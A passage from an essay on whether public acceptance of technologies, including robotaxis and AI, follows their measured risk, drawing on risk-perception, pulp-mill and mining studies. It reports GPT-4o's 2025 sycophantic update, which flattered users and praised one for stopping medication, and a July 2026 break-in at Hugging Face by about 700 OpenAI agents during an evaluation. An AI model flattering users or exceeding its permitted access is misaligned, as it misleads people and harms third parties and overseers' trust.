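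There is some evidence that lay people are bad at estimating risk. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. People also exaggerate the frequency of particular causes, partly because some deaths are more memorable. These errors make public opinion less reliable as evidence of danger.

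But error explains only part of the gap. When asked to estimate annual deaths rather than "risk", lay people gave answers fairly close to the technical estimates. Slovic and colleagues infer that lay people use "risk" to include things a death rate leaves out, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

A hypothetical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, and a hypothetical road kills ten people every year. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year, so an analyst who multiplies probability by harm will rate them as equally risky. But a resident who fears the plant more has not necessarily miscalculated. The accident could destroy a whole town, and the 1 in 1,000 estimate is hard to check against the plant's record, which will show no deaths in most years.

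Concern about catastrophe can still rest on a wrong estimate. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it in a given year were about two million to one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the official one excludes later deaths from cancer, but that may not explain the whole difference. Respondents had a legitimate reason to care about disasters, but many may have overestimated how bad one would be.

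Other critics thought the debate about perception addressed the wrong question. According to Slovic and colleagues, Harry Otway, who had earlier reanalysed Starr's data, and Kerry Thomas believed that arguments about risk are really about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate and distribute hazards and benefits fairly. Steve Rayner and Robin Cantor similarly argued that people ask how fair a technology is. If these critics are right, much opposition was about legitimacy and is weak evidence that a technology is unsafe.

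### How concern grows or fades

Psychological traits cannot fully explain why one hazard becomes a national controversy while a deadlier one attracts little notice. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed that information about a hazard passes through a series of "stations", including scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on with more or less emphasis. People then act on what they have heard, for example by protesting or refusing to buy a product, and their actions affect companies, regulation and sometimes the hazard itself.

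Kasperson and colleagues' main example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Their examples of the reverse, which they call attenuation, include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes, all well-documented dangers that aroused relatively little public concern.

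The reaction to Three Mile Island may have been reasonable. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat an accident as information about future trouble. A crash on a familiar road tells drivers little they did not know, but a serious failure at a reactor may show that experts understand the technology less well than they had claimed. If so, it makes sense to raise one's estimate of the danger even if nobody died.

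The amplification framework describes such episodes better than it predicts them. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which hazards cause controversy. They also rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. Anyone who uses public opinion as evidence of safety cannot fully accept this, because the method requires some measure of harm that does not depend on opinion.

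### Smell, steam and dioxin at 14 pulp mills

Gunningham and colleagues' study of pulp mills, which distinguished the legal, social and economic licences, also shows in detail which dangers people object to. The researchers chose bleached-pulp mills with the same production technology, so that differences between them would come more from their surroundings than from their machinery. Seven were in Washington State and Georgia, four in British Columbia and three in Australia and New Zealand. The team conducted about 70 interviews and collected pollution records for most of the mills.

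Neighbours complained most about the smell. One mill had been receiving 300 to 350 odour complaints a year. It spent $13 million on an odour-control system that the law did not require, and in the year of the interview it had received only about 50 complaints so far. At another mill, thousands of motorists could see steam rising from the stack every day. The steam was 99.5% water, but the managers considered condensers worth the money to keep public goodwill. A mill in Georgia dealt with the colour of its waste water, although its permit did not cover colour.

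Regulators generally gave smell a low priority because they looked for demonstrable harm to health or ecosystems. They thought companies were spending millions on a nuisance. The neighbours' objections may have been better founded than that view suggests, since some officials feared that the smell could indicate a more serious health hazard, and one set of American pulp-mill rules treats the sulphur compounds that cause it as a health matter.

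Dioxin, a highly toxic and persistent by-product of bleaching with chlorine, has no smell to alert neighbours. In November 1988 it was found in shellfish near one of the mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace and other groups began a campaign that included climbing a company's office tower to hang a banner. The province tightened its pollution rules the following year, and in 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds, the class that includes dioxin, from their discharges by the end of 2002. Greenpeace also organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper.

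In 1991 the province's mills discharged between 0.6 and 6 kilograms of these compounds per ton of pulp. By 1998 the range had fallen to between 0.2 and about 0.7. Discharges fell much less in the United States, which had no equivalent rule and fewer mills exporting to Europe. The campaign was clearly important, but it worked largely through new laws and foreign customers, and Gunningham and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure its separate effect.

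The dioxin campaign depended on more than the danger itself. Chemists had only recently learned to detect dioxin at such low levels. The public had already heard that it was toxic, and Gunningham and colleagues think the discovery would otherwise have ended up as a footnote in an obscure journal. Dioxin was also present in nappies and coffee filters, which gave shoppers a personal reason to care. If it had been just as toxic but confined to a remote river, the boycott would have been much harder to organise.

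Two mills in the same American state operated under the same laws and regulators, but the one with the better environmental record faced much more public pressure. That mill had an exemplary record and stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in full view of office workers and close to several environmental groups. The other had a relatively poor record and was the main employer in an isolated company town.

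Gunningham and colleagues think the pressure was a major reason the city mill was cleaner. This complicates comparing opinion with measured risk, because successful objections reduce the risk that people objected to. A researcher who arrives afterwards will find a clean mill and a vocal public, and may conclude that the public was wrong, even though the complaints helped make the mill clean.

### Accepted products that proved deadly

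A lack of public opposition has not reliably meant that a product was safe. Builders used asbestos in homes, schools and ships for much of the twentieth century because it resists fire. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after people inhale the fibres. Motorists bought leaded petrol for decades before governments phased it out because of the harm lead does, especially to children's brains. Both products were useful immediately, but their harms emerged slowly and were hard for any one victim to trace to the cause.

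The public does not always get the information it would need to object. Leaded petrol also released ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency responded to public worries about food and groundwater in 1984 by concentrating on those two sources of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also significant. People heard about the cancer risk from contaminated food and water but not about the risk from the air.

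Sometimes people do object and the authorities ignore them. Gunningham and colleagues describe an asbestos mine where dust levels far exceeded the legal limit. Workers and local residents complained, but the regulators were so close to the company that they disregarded the complaints and warned the company before inspections.

Smoking is different again, because ignorance of the risks does not explain why people accept it today. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, participants thought smokers knew the risks almost precisely and took them voluntarily. Most people who accept smoking on those terms are not claiming it is safe. They may accept it because they think adults should be free to take the risk.

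### Objection as a diagnostic test

Public objection can be treated like a medical test that sometimes misses a disease and sometimes raises a false alarm. Suppose that 20% of deployments are unsafe, and that the public objects to 60% of the unsafe ones and 40% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented. The studies of risk perception cannot supply real ones, because they asked people to rate broad activities and not to accept or reject particular projects. Out of 1,000 deployments, the results would be:

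| | Public objects | Public accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Safe | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

An objection raises the probability that a deployment is unsafe from 20% to about 27% (120 ÷ 440), while acceptance lowers it to about 14% (80 ÷ 560). Neither comes close to settling whether a deployment is safe. A government that stopped every deployment the public objected to would stop 320 safe ones along with 120 unsafe ones, and would still let 80 unsafe ones through. People still argue about cases such as Brent Spar and the nuclear plants that opposition stopped partly because false alarms can block safe projects.

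The result depends heavily on the two rates of objection, and the pulp mills suggest that these vary with the kind of harm and with who lives nearby. If the harm is invisible and falls on communities that rarely organise, people might object to only 30% of unsafe deployments but still to 40% of safe ones. An objection would then lower the probability that a deployment is unsafe from 20% to about 16%.

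An objection also raises the estimated risk less when there is already good evidence of safety. Suppose a formal safety test fails 90% of unsafe deployments and 10% of safe ones. Of the original 1,000 deployments, 20 unsafe and 720 safe ones would pass, so a deployment that passes has a 2.7% chance of being unsafe. If the public still objects to 60% of unsafe deployments and 40% of safe ones, an objection to a deployment that passed raises that chance to only 4%.

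That calculation assumes that the public's mistakes are unrelated to the test's, which may be false, since residents might notice a type of harm that the test never looked for. The calculation also counts every objection equally. Suppose that the council with the AI housing system counted only objections that identified a specific fault, such as misread disability claims, and that people raised such objections to 50% of the unsafe systems that had passed the test and 5% of the safe ones. They would then have objected to 10 unsafe systems and 36 safe ones, so a system that drew such an objection would have about a 22% chance of being unsafe, eight times the chance after the test alone.

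## Does public acceptance of AI follow its risk?

Public acceptance of an AI system follows its risk only weakly where researchers can measure that risk. The best data are on robotaxis, because American companies must report their crashes. Harm from chatbots is harder to count. For catastrophes that have not happened, researchers can compare public opinion only with experts' forecasts.

### The crash record of robotaxis

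Waymo carries passengers in several American cities in cars with no human driver. The newest peer-reviewed study of its crashes, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), comes from Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares the crashes Waymo reported under federal rules with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. It did not do significantly worse in any of 11 types of crash.

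Waymo has since extended the figures to cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, also provides an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), because companies had to report even minor scrapes.

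| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer |
| Waymo's later figures | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo's later figures | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
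| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any that people would normally report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any injury | 81% fewer |

Waymo and the insurers' institute almost agree on injuries, but both rely on the same federal crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies. Waymo also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, its advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

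The results are less certain for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

Other limits affect every row of the table. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths alone reliably. The other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's good record may not hold for robotaxis in general.

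Crash rates also omit some of the things that annoy or endanger a city's residents, so a resident could accept every figure in the table and still object to robotaxis. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that Waymo cars have parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles, and that they spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

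### Fear and trust of robotaxis

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that over roughly the same years, American drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in a fully automated robotaxi but more comfortable with fully automated trains.

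Other surveys have found little change. The market research company J.D. Power scored Americans' confidence in self-driving vehicles at 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as a year earlier (Auto Dealer Today, *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic*, 2026). The motoring association AAA found that 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car in 2025, up from 9% in 2024 (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Kelley Blue Book gives the 2022 figure as 15% and the survey's margin of error as 4.4 points, so the latest rise may be partly chance. Opinion may have started to improve since then. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reported in October 2026 that Americans were warming to the cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* found that the British were the most wary of the eight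 publics, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

These surveys mostly ask about self-driving vehicles in general, so a respondent who distrusts them may be thinking of a company with a worse record than Waymo's. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026, comes closer to a fair test because people there can choose between Waymo and an Uber with a driver. Only 9% considered driverless cars such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). But LAist gives the figure for ride-hailing cars with drivers as 12%, so people in Los Angeles seem to consider cars dangerous with or without a driver.

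Public opinion of robotaxis in Los Angeles did not follow the crash record. Waymo reports 0.86 injury crashes per million miles for its cars there and 2.49 for human drivers, but residents did not view robotaxis more favorably than human drivers. University researchers could not tell whether residents distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it.

The same residents did recognise one safety advantage of driverless cars, which 23% considered safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Anyone can work out that a driverless car has no driver to harass passengers, but the difference in crash rates appears only in statistics.

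People also can't learn how safe a robotaxi is by riding in one. ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* (2024) reports that 76% of passengers who have tried a robotaxi are confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general population. Some of those passengers must have been more confident to begin with, since they chose to ride. Someone who rides 1,000 miles a year would expect an injury crash about every 1,500 years at Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million miles, and every 265 years at the human rate of 3.77. Both intervals are much longer than a lifetime, so passengers can't detect the difference from their own rides, and they would probably be just as confident in a robotaxi that was five times as dangerous.

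People's comfort with self-driving vehicles also depends on whether they have to share the road with them. In a J.D. Power (2026) survey, Americans were more comfortable with self-driving vehicles delivering goods than with any other use, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with a fully automated truck.

### User ratings and complaints about GPT-4o

Chatbot companies can measure approval without a survey because users rate answers while using the product. ChatGPT users, for example, can give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 these ratings contributed to a model that flattered people.

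On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, with answers that praised users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

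OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

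Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who received the new version with everyone else's. Both gave good results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

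The wider public then found the fault within days and posted examples online, including a conversation in which ChatGPT congratulated a user for stopping their medication. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Users' approval misled OpenAI in this case, while their complaints informed it of the problem. One reason is that each rating covers a single answer and comes from the person being flattered, who is badly placed to recognise the flattery. The complaints often came from people reading someone else's conversation, and they included the text, so anyone could check them. Suppose that users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones. A thumbs-up is then slight evidence that the answer was flattery. Training can turn that slight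 preference into a habit of flattery in the model, because it repeatedly favours the better-rated kind of answer.

Nearly everything known about the internal tests comes from OpenAI, whose posts give no figures for the A/B test, so it is hard to say how strongly users preferred the sycophantic version.

Complaints also expose some faults much better than others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin with the developer's choices about design and release, such as how it collects and uses data, which users can't see on the screen.

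A very different protest followed when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over users' objections, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people.

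Many of the users who protested the loss of GPT-4o said that they valued its warmth. The version they wanted to keep was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025, but it still did worse than GPT-5 on one measure of safety. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. The protest was good evidence that these users would lose something they cared about, and perhaps that some had come to depend on it, but not that GPT-5 was more dangerous.

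### The Queensland survey and the aviation standard

There are no crash reports or screenshots for catastrophic risk, but Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, has asked how much risk people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

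The "4,000 times" in the title is the ratio of the risk experts see in AI to the risk of flying. Noetel puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year and likens AI to five Boeing Dreamliner crashes every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that would be some 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the aviation figure.

The figure of 600,000 deaths a year has to be an average over possible futures, since AI is not killing that many people now. The article does not show the calculation, but Noetel's range for catastrophic risk, 2% to 12% by 2100, matches the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of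 causing human extinction. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. If we assume a population of 8 billion, a period of 75 years, and exactly a tenth of humanity killed in any catastrophe short of extinction, these forecasts give average yearly deaths very close to Noetel's figures.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
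| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | About 3,900 | About 27,700 |

Noetel gives the multiples as 4,000 and 30,000. Another calculation could produce the same numbers, but this one reproduces both.

If this is the right measure, about two thirds of the superforecasters' total comes from a 0.38% chance of extinction, which cannot be checked against any record. The multiple would be about 1,500 if they had put extinction at zero and kept the chance of catastrophe at 2.13%. The AI experts' multiple is seven times the superforecasters'. Neither group has past AI catastrophes to base its estimates on, whereas the aviation figure is based on recorded deaths.

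The choice of denominator matters too. Noetel also quotes aviation's risk per flight, one death in 30 million. If people made a trillion requests to AI systems a year, an invented but not absurd number, 592,000 deaths would be one for every 1.7 million requests, only 18 times the risk of a flight. Comparing total deaths seems fairer, though, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI.

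Noetel's broader conclusion, that AI fails the aviation standard, is more robust than the multiple of 4,000. For AI's expected toll to be as low as 150 deaths a year, the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 71,000. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should agree that AI fails the standard, even if they reject the multiple.

It is less clear that Australians would insist on the standard. A 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe still implies about 53,000 expected deaths a year, more than 350 times as many as aviation causes. Yet 80% supported the delay that would still leave the risk at 0.5%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 74% wanted aviation-level safety but supported a plan that fell far short of it. They may have supported the plan because they preferred less risk to more. If so, "at least as safe as flying"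 looks more like a hope than a condition for accepting AI.

Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers show how people would weigh a risk once a researcher has told them its size, but not whether they have an accurate idea of the risk beforehand. Public opinion can't indicate how safe AI is unless they do. Australians gave more ordinary reasons for avoiding AI, with 57% citing privacy and 32% citing distrust of the companies that make it.

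### Experts and the public

Without a record of harm, expert judgment is the obvious substitute for measuring risk, and experts are less worried than the public about most uses of AI. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 scenarios from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

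They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario overall. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree about how risky and how useful a scenario was and still disagree about whether it was desirable. More information about the risk would not settle this, because they disagree about how much risk the benefit justifies.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with more than half of each worried that the government would not go far enough.

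Some of the gap between practitioners and the public has little to do with danger. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. This question is about what companies have a right to do. Knowing how a model works gives practitioners no special authority on it, and they may benefit if companies are free to use the material. Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, Reddit and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

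A different panel of experts appears far more alarmed than the public. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study. Participants in such a study see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards, they put five risks above 10%.

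"Catastrophic" has a much broader meaning in this study than in the forecasting tournament. A million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that the probabilities summarise what experts believe rather than how often such events happen. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The panel was not necessarily predicting that, because the risks overlap heavily, but the individual figures are hard to accept literally. The study also does not independently confirm the gap that Noetel describes, because Noetel led its analysis.

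The two sets of experts do not necessarily contradict each other. Brauner and colleagues asked academics to rate a broad mixture of scenarios, many of them pleasant, while Saeri and colleagues asked only about risks and focused on the worst outcomes. People willing to answer several rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Either way, expert opinion cannot serve as the benchmark that death statistics provided in research on older technologies, because whether the public seems too frightened of AI or not nearly frightened enough depends on which panel is used.

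### Opinion before and after incidents

Public opinion clearly moved after one serious accident, as it should if it responds to evidence of danger. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the figure rose to 73% in the next AAA survey, which followed several widely reported crashes. By 2025 it was back to about 60%.

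The drivers AAA surveyed had some reason to be more afraid. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, and human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a single death suggested that Uber's cars were unusually dangerous. The death was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which AAA's question also covered.

Opinion can also shift without an accident, as Americans' concern about AI did after the launch of ChatGPT.

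A better test of whether acceptance of frontier AI follows its risk would be the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation that the independent evaluator METR published in August. Pew's survey of concern about AI in June, just before the break-in, provides a baseline. A fair comparison would require asking a similar sample the same question soon afterwards, and preferably also asking whether people had heard of the break-in. With samples of about 3,500, a change of less than three points could easily be chance. The robotaxi surveys that Broderick and YouGov reported in the autumn came after the break-in, but they can't serve as the follow-up survey because they concern a different technology.

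Even a sharp rise in public concern would add little evidence of danger beyond what METR found, because the public would be reacting to news of the same event. Anyone who has already raised their estimate of the danger because of the break-in should not raise it again because the polls moved.

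## What earns public acceptance

If people's acceptance of a technology is only loosely related to its risk, something else must explain much of it. Research on mining suggests that people accept a project largely because they trust the company behind it, and that they trust companies that treat them fairly and do little damage. The evidence on AI is thinner, but trust in institutions seems to matter for AI too, although less consistently.

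### The Moffat-Zhang model

The most influential model comes from Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, a longitudinal study of residents in an Australian mining region. Three things affected how trustworthy residents thought the company was:

- the damage the mine did to social infrastructure, such as housing and local services
- the quality of residents' contact with company staff
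- procedural fairness in those dealings

Trust in turn affected whether residents accepted the mine. If the same model applies to the housing case, an applicant who gets an evasive answer from the council will trust it less and so be less willing to accept its AI system, even if the system ranked the application correctly.

Moffat and Zhang used path analysis, which fits several linked equations to survey answers. In simplified form, the model is:

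trust = a × impacts + b × contact quality + c × fairness

acceptance = d × trust

The effect of fairness on acceptance is then c × d. If a one-unit rise in perceived fairness goes with 0.4 units more trust, and a one-unit rise in trust goes with 0.6 units more acceptance (both numbers are invented), fairness adds 0.24 units of acceptance through trust. The full model also includes a direct effect of impacts on acceptance, but that effect turned out to be small.

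The researcher chooses the direction of the arrows before fitting the equations, and the data can't prove the choice right. Residents who already like the mine may remember its staff as fair and polite, in which case acceptance produces the perception of fairness. A third factor may also produce both. Someone whose brother works at the mine will probably hear better things about the company and also want it to stay open. Surveying people more than once helps establish which opinion came first, but it doesn't rule out a third factor like the brother's job.

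*On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020) repeated the test of the model on 403 people living near a mine in Portugal and got broadly the same results. But about half of them said that the company had never contacted them, while the average rating for the quality of contact was 7.98 out of 10. If these people rated the contact too, their answers probably expressed general goodwill. Answers to the three questions about fairness were also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.54 where researchers usually want at least 0.7.

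Kleene also measured the mine's benefits and harms on separate scales. Moffat and Zhang had used a single scale from bad to good, which can't describe a resident who welcomes the new road but resents the higher rents. With separate scales, the benefits had more influence than the harms. Kleene divided trust as well, into trust in the company's competence, which averaged 8.51 out of 10, and trust in its integrity, which averaged 7.06. People can evidently be more confident that a company knows how to run a mine than that it will behave well.

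### Fair shares, fair procedure and confidence in government

Most people never meet anyone from a mining company, so their acceptance of mining must depend on something other than contact with its staff. In *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. Acceptance was predicted by whether people thought the benefits of mining were fairly shared, whether they thought the industry listened to the public, and whether they had confidence in the laws and authorities that govern it. Each of these predicted acceptance partly by raising trust in the industry and partly independently of that trust.

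The importance of each predictor varied between countries, so a company can't assume that what works in Australia will work in Chile. Results from other versions of the model also suggest that the important predictors depend on the setting. *Social licence to operate model*, a study of the Brazilian Amazon, found that the strongest variable was environmental protection, which the researchers had added partly because of recent mining disasters in Brazil. *Social Licence to Operate and Major Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on more than 1,500 responses in Australia, found that perceived benefits and risks had large effects on acceptance, and that much of the influence of other factors came through them.

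*Australian attitudes toward mining* (Moffat, McCrea and colleagues, 2024) reports the newest national survey of Australians, with 6,448 responses. Procedural fairness was the strongest driver of trust, followed by confidence that governments and the law can hold the industry to account. Confidence that mining communities can do so ranked third, though it had not been a significant driver in 2014 or 2017. Fair distribution of benefits also raised trust, and perceived environmental damage lowered it.

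Respondents to the same survey gave different priorities when asked directly what would make mining for critical minerals more acceptable. The five highest-rated of 13 conditions all concerned the treatment of workers or the environment, such as protecting staff from sexual harassment and restoring land after mining. People may not know what drives their own trust, or the path model may overstate the role of being heard because people who trust the industry also assume that it listens. Voconiq, which ran the survey, has a commercial interest in the subject, as does CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Former CSIRO researchers founded Voconiq to help businesses build relationships with communities, and CSIRO sells similar research to industry.

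### The CSIRO experiment

An experiment can test cause more directly because it assigns people to treatments at random. In *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, a 2018 report for the Australian government, McCrea, Walton and Measham asked Australians outside the big cities to imagine that a fictitious company, Nortor Mining Corporation, planned a mine near them. Each participant read one of four letters from the company and then answered questions on seven-point scales. The reported sample was 1,221 people, but the four groups add up to 1,121.

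The basic letter described the mine and invited residents to a meeting. A second version added that the project would bring 200 to 400 continuing local jobs. A third instead promised a nine-member committee with five places for residents, described the state's environmental rules and the heavy penalties for breaking them, and explained how to comment on the company's plans. The fourth combined the basic letter with the additions from the second and third.

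| What the researchers measured | Information about benefits | Information about governance and engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | Improved | No effect |
| Fair distribution of benefits | Improved | No effect |
| Procedural fairness | No effect | Improved |
| Confidence in governance | No effect | Improved |
| Trust in the company | No effect | Improved |
| Perceived negative impacts | No effect | No effect |
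| Acceptance of the mine | No effect | Increased |
| Intention to oppose it | No effect | Reduced |

The effects were small, and the letter with both kinds of information did no better than expected from their separate effects. The effects were similar for iron ore, coal, technology metals and coal seam gas, although people accepted gas significantly less than the other three.

The comparison between jobs and governance was not quite even, because the governance text was much longer and made strong commitments, while a few hundred jobs is a modest offer. McCrea and colleagues acknowledge this, and a promise of 2,000 jobs might have done better. Participants also answered right after reading a letter about an imaginary mine, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would last or what would happen if the company broke its promises.

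When McCrea and colleagues fitted a path model to the same respondents' answers, perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance. Yet the letter about jobs raised perceived benefits without significantly raising acceptance. The letter may have changed people's views too little for an effect on acceptance to be detectable. Or people who like mining for other reasons may rate its benefits highly, in which case advertising the benefits would achieve less than the model implies. A company relying only on the path model would advertise jobs, although the experiment favours setting up the committee.

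All four letters described the same mine, so acceptance rose without any change to the pit, the dust or the water. The participants weren't necessarily mistaken, since a committee with a majority of residents might catch problems early. But the state's rules and penalties would have applied whether or not the letter mentioned them. Anyone who treats acceptance as evidence of safety therefore needs to know what people had been told and whether it was true.

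### Trust in the institutions around AI

The mining model assumes that people know who runs the mine, but people often don't know that an AI system is involved. Knowles and Richards (2021) build a different account of trust on this fact in *The Sanction of Authority*. In the usual account, a person assesses whether something is trustworthy, decides to take the risk and acts. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can't do any of these with AI. Most people lack the expertise to assess a system, can't tell what risks they are running, and have no real opportunity to refuse, because other people use the AI on them.

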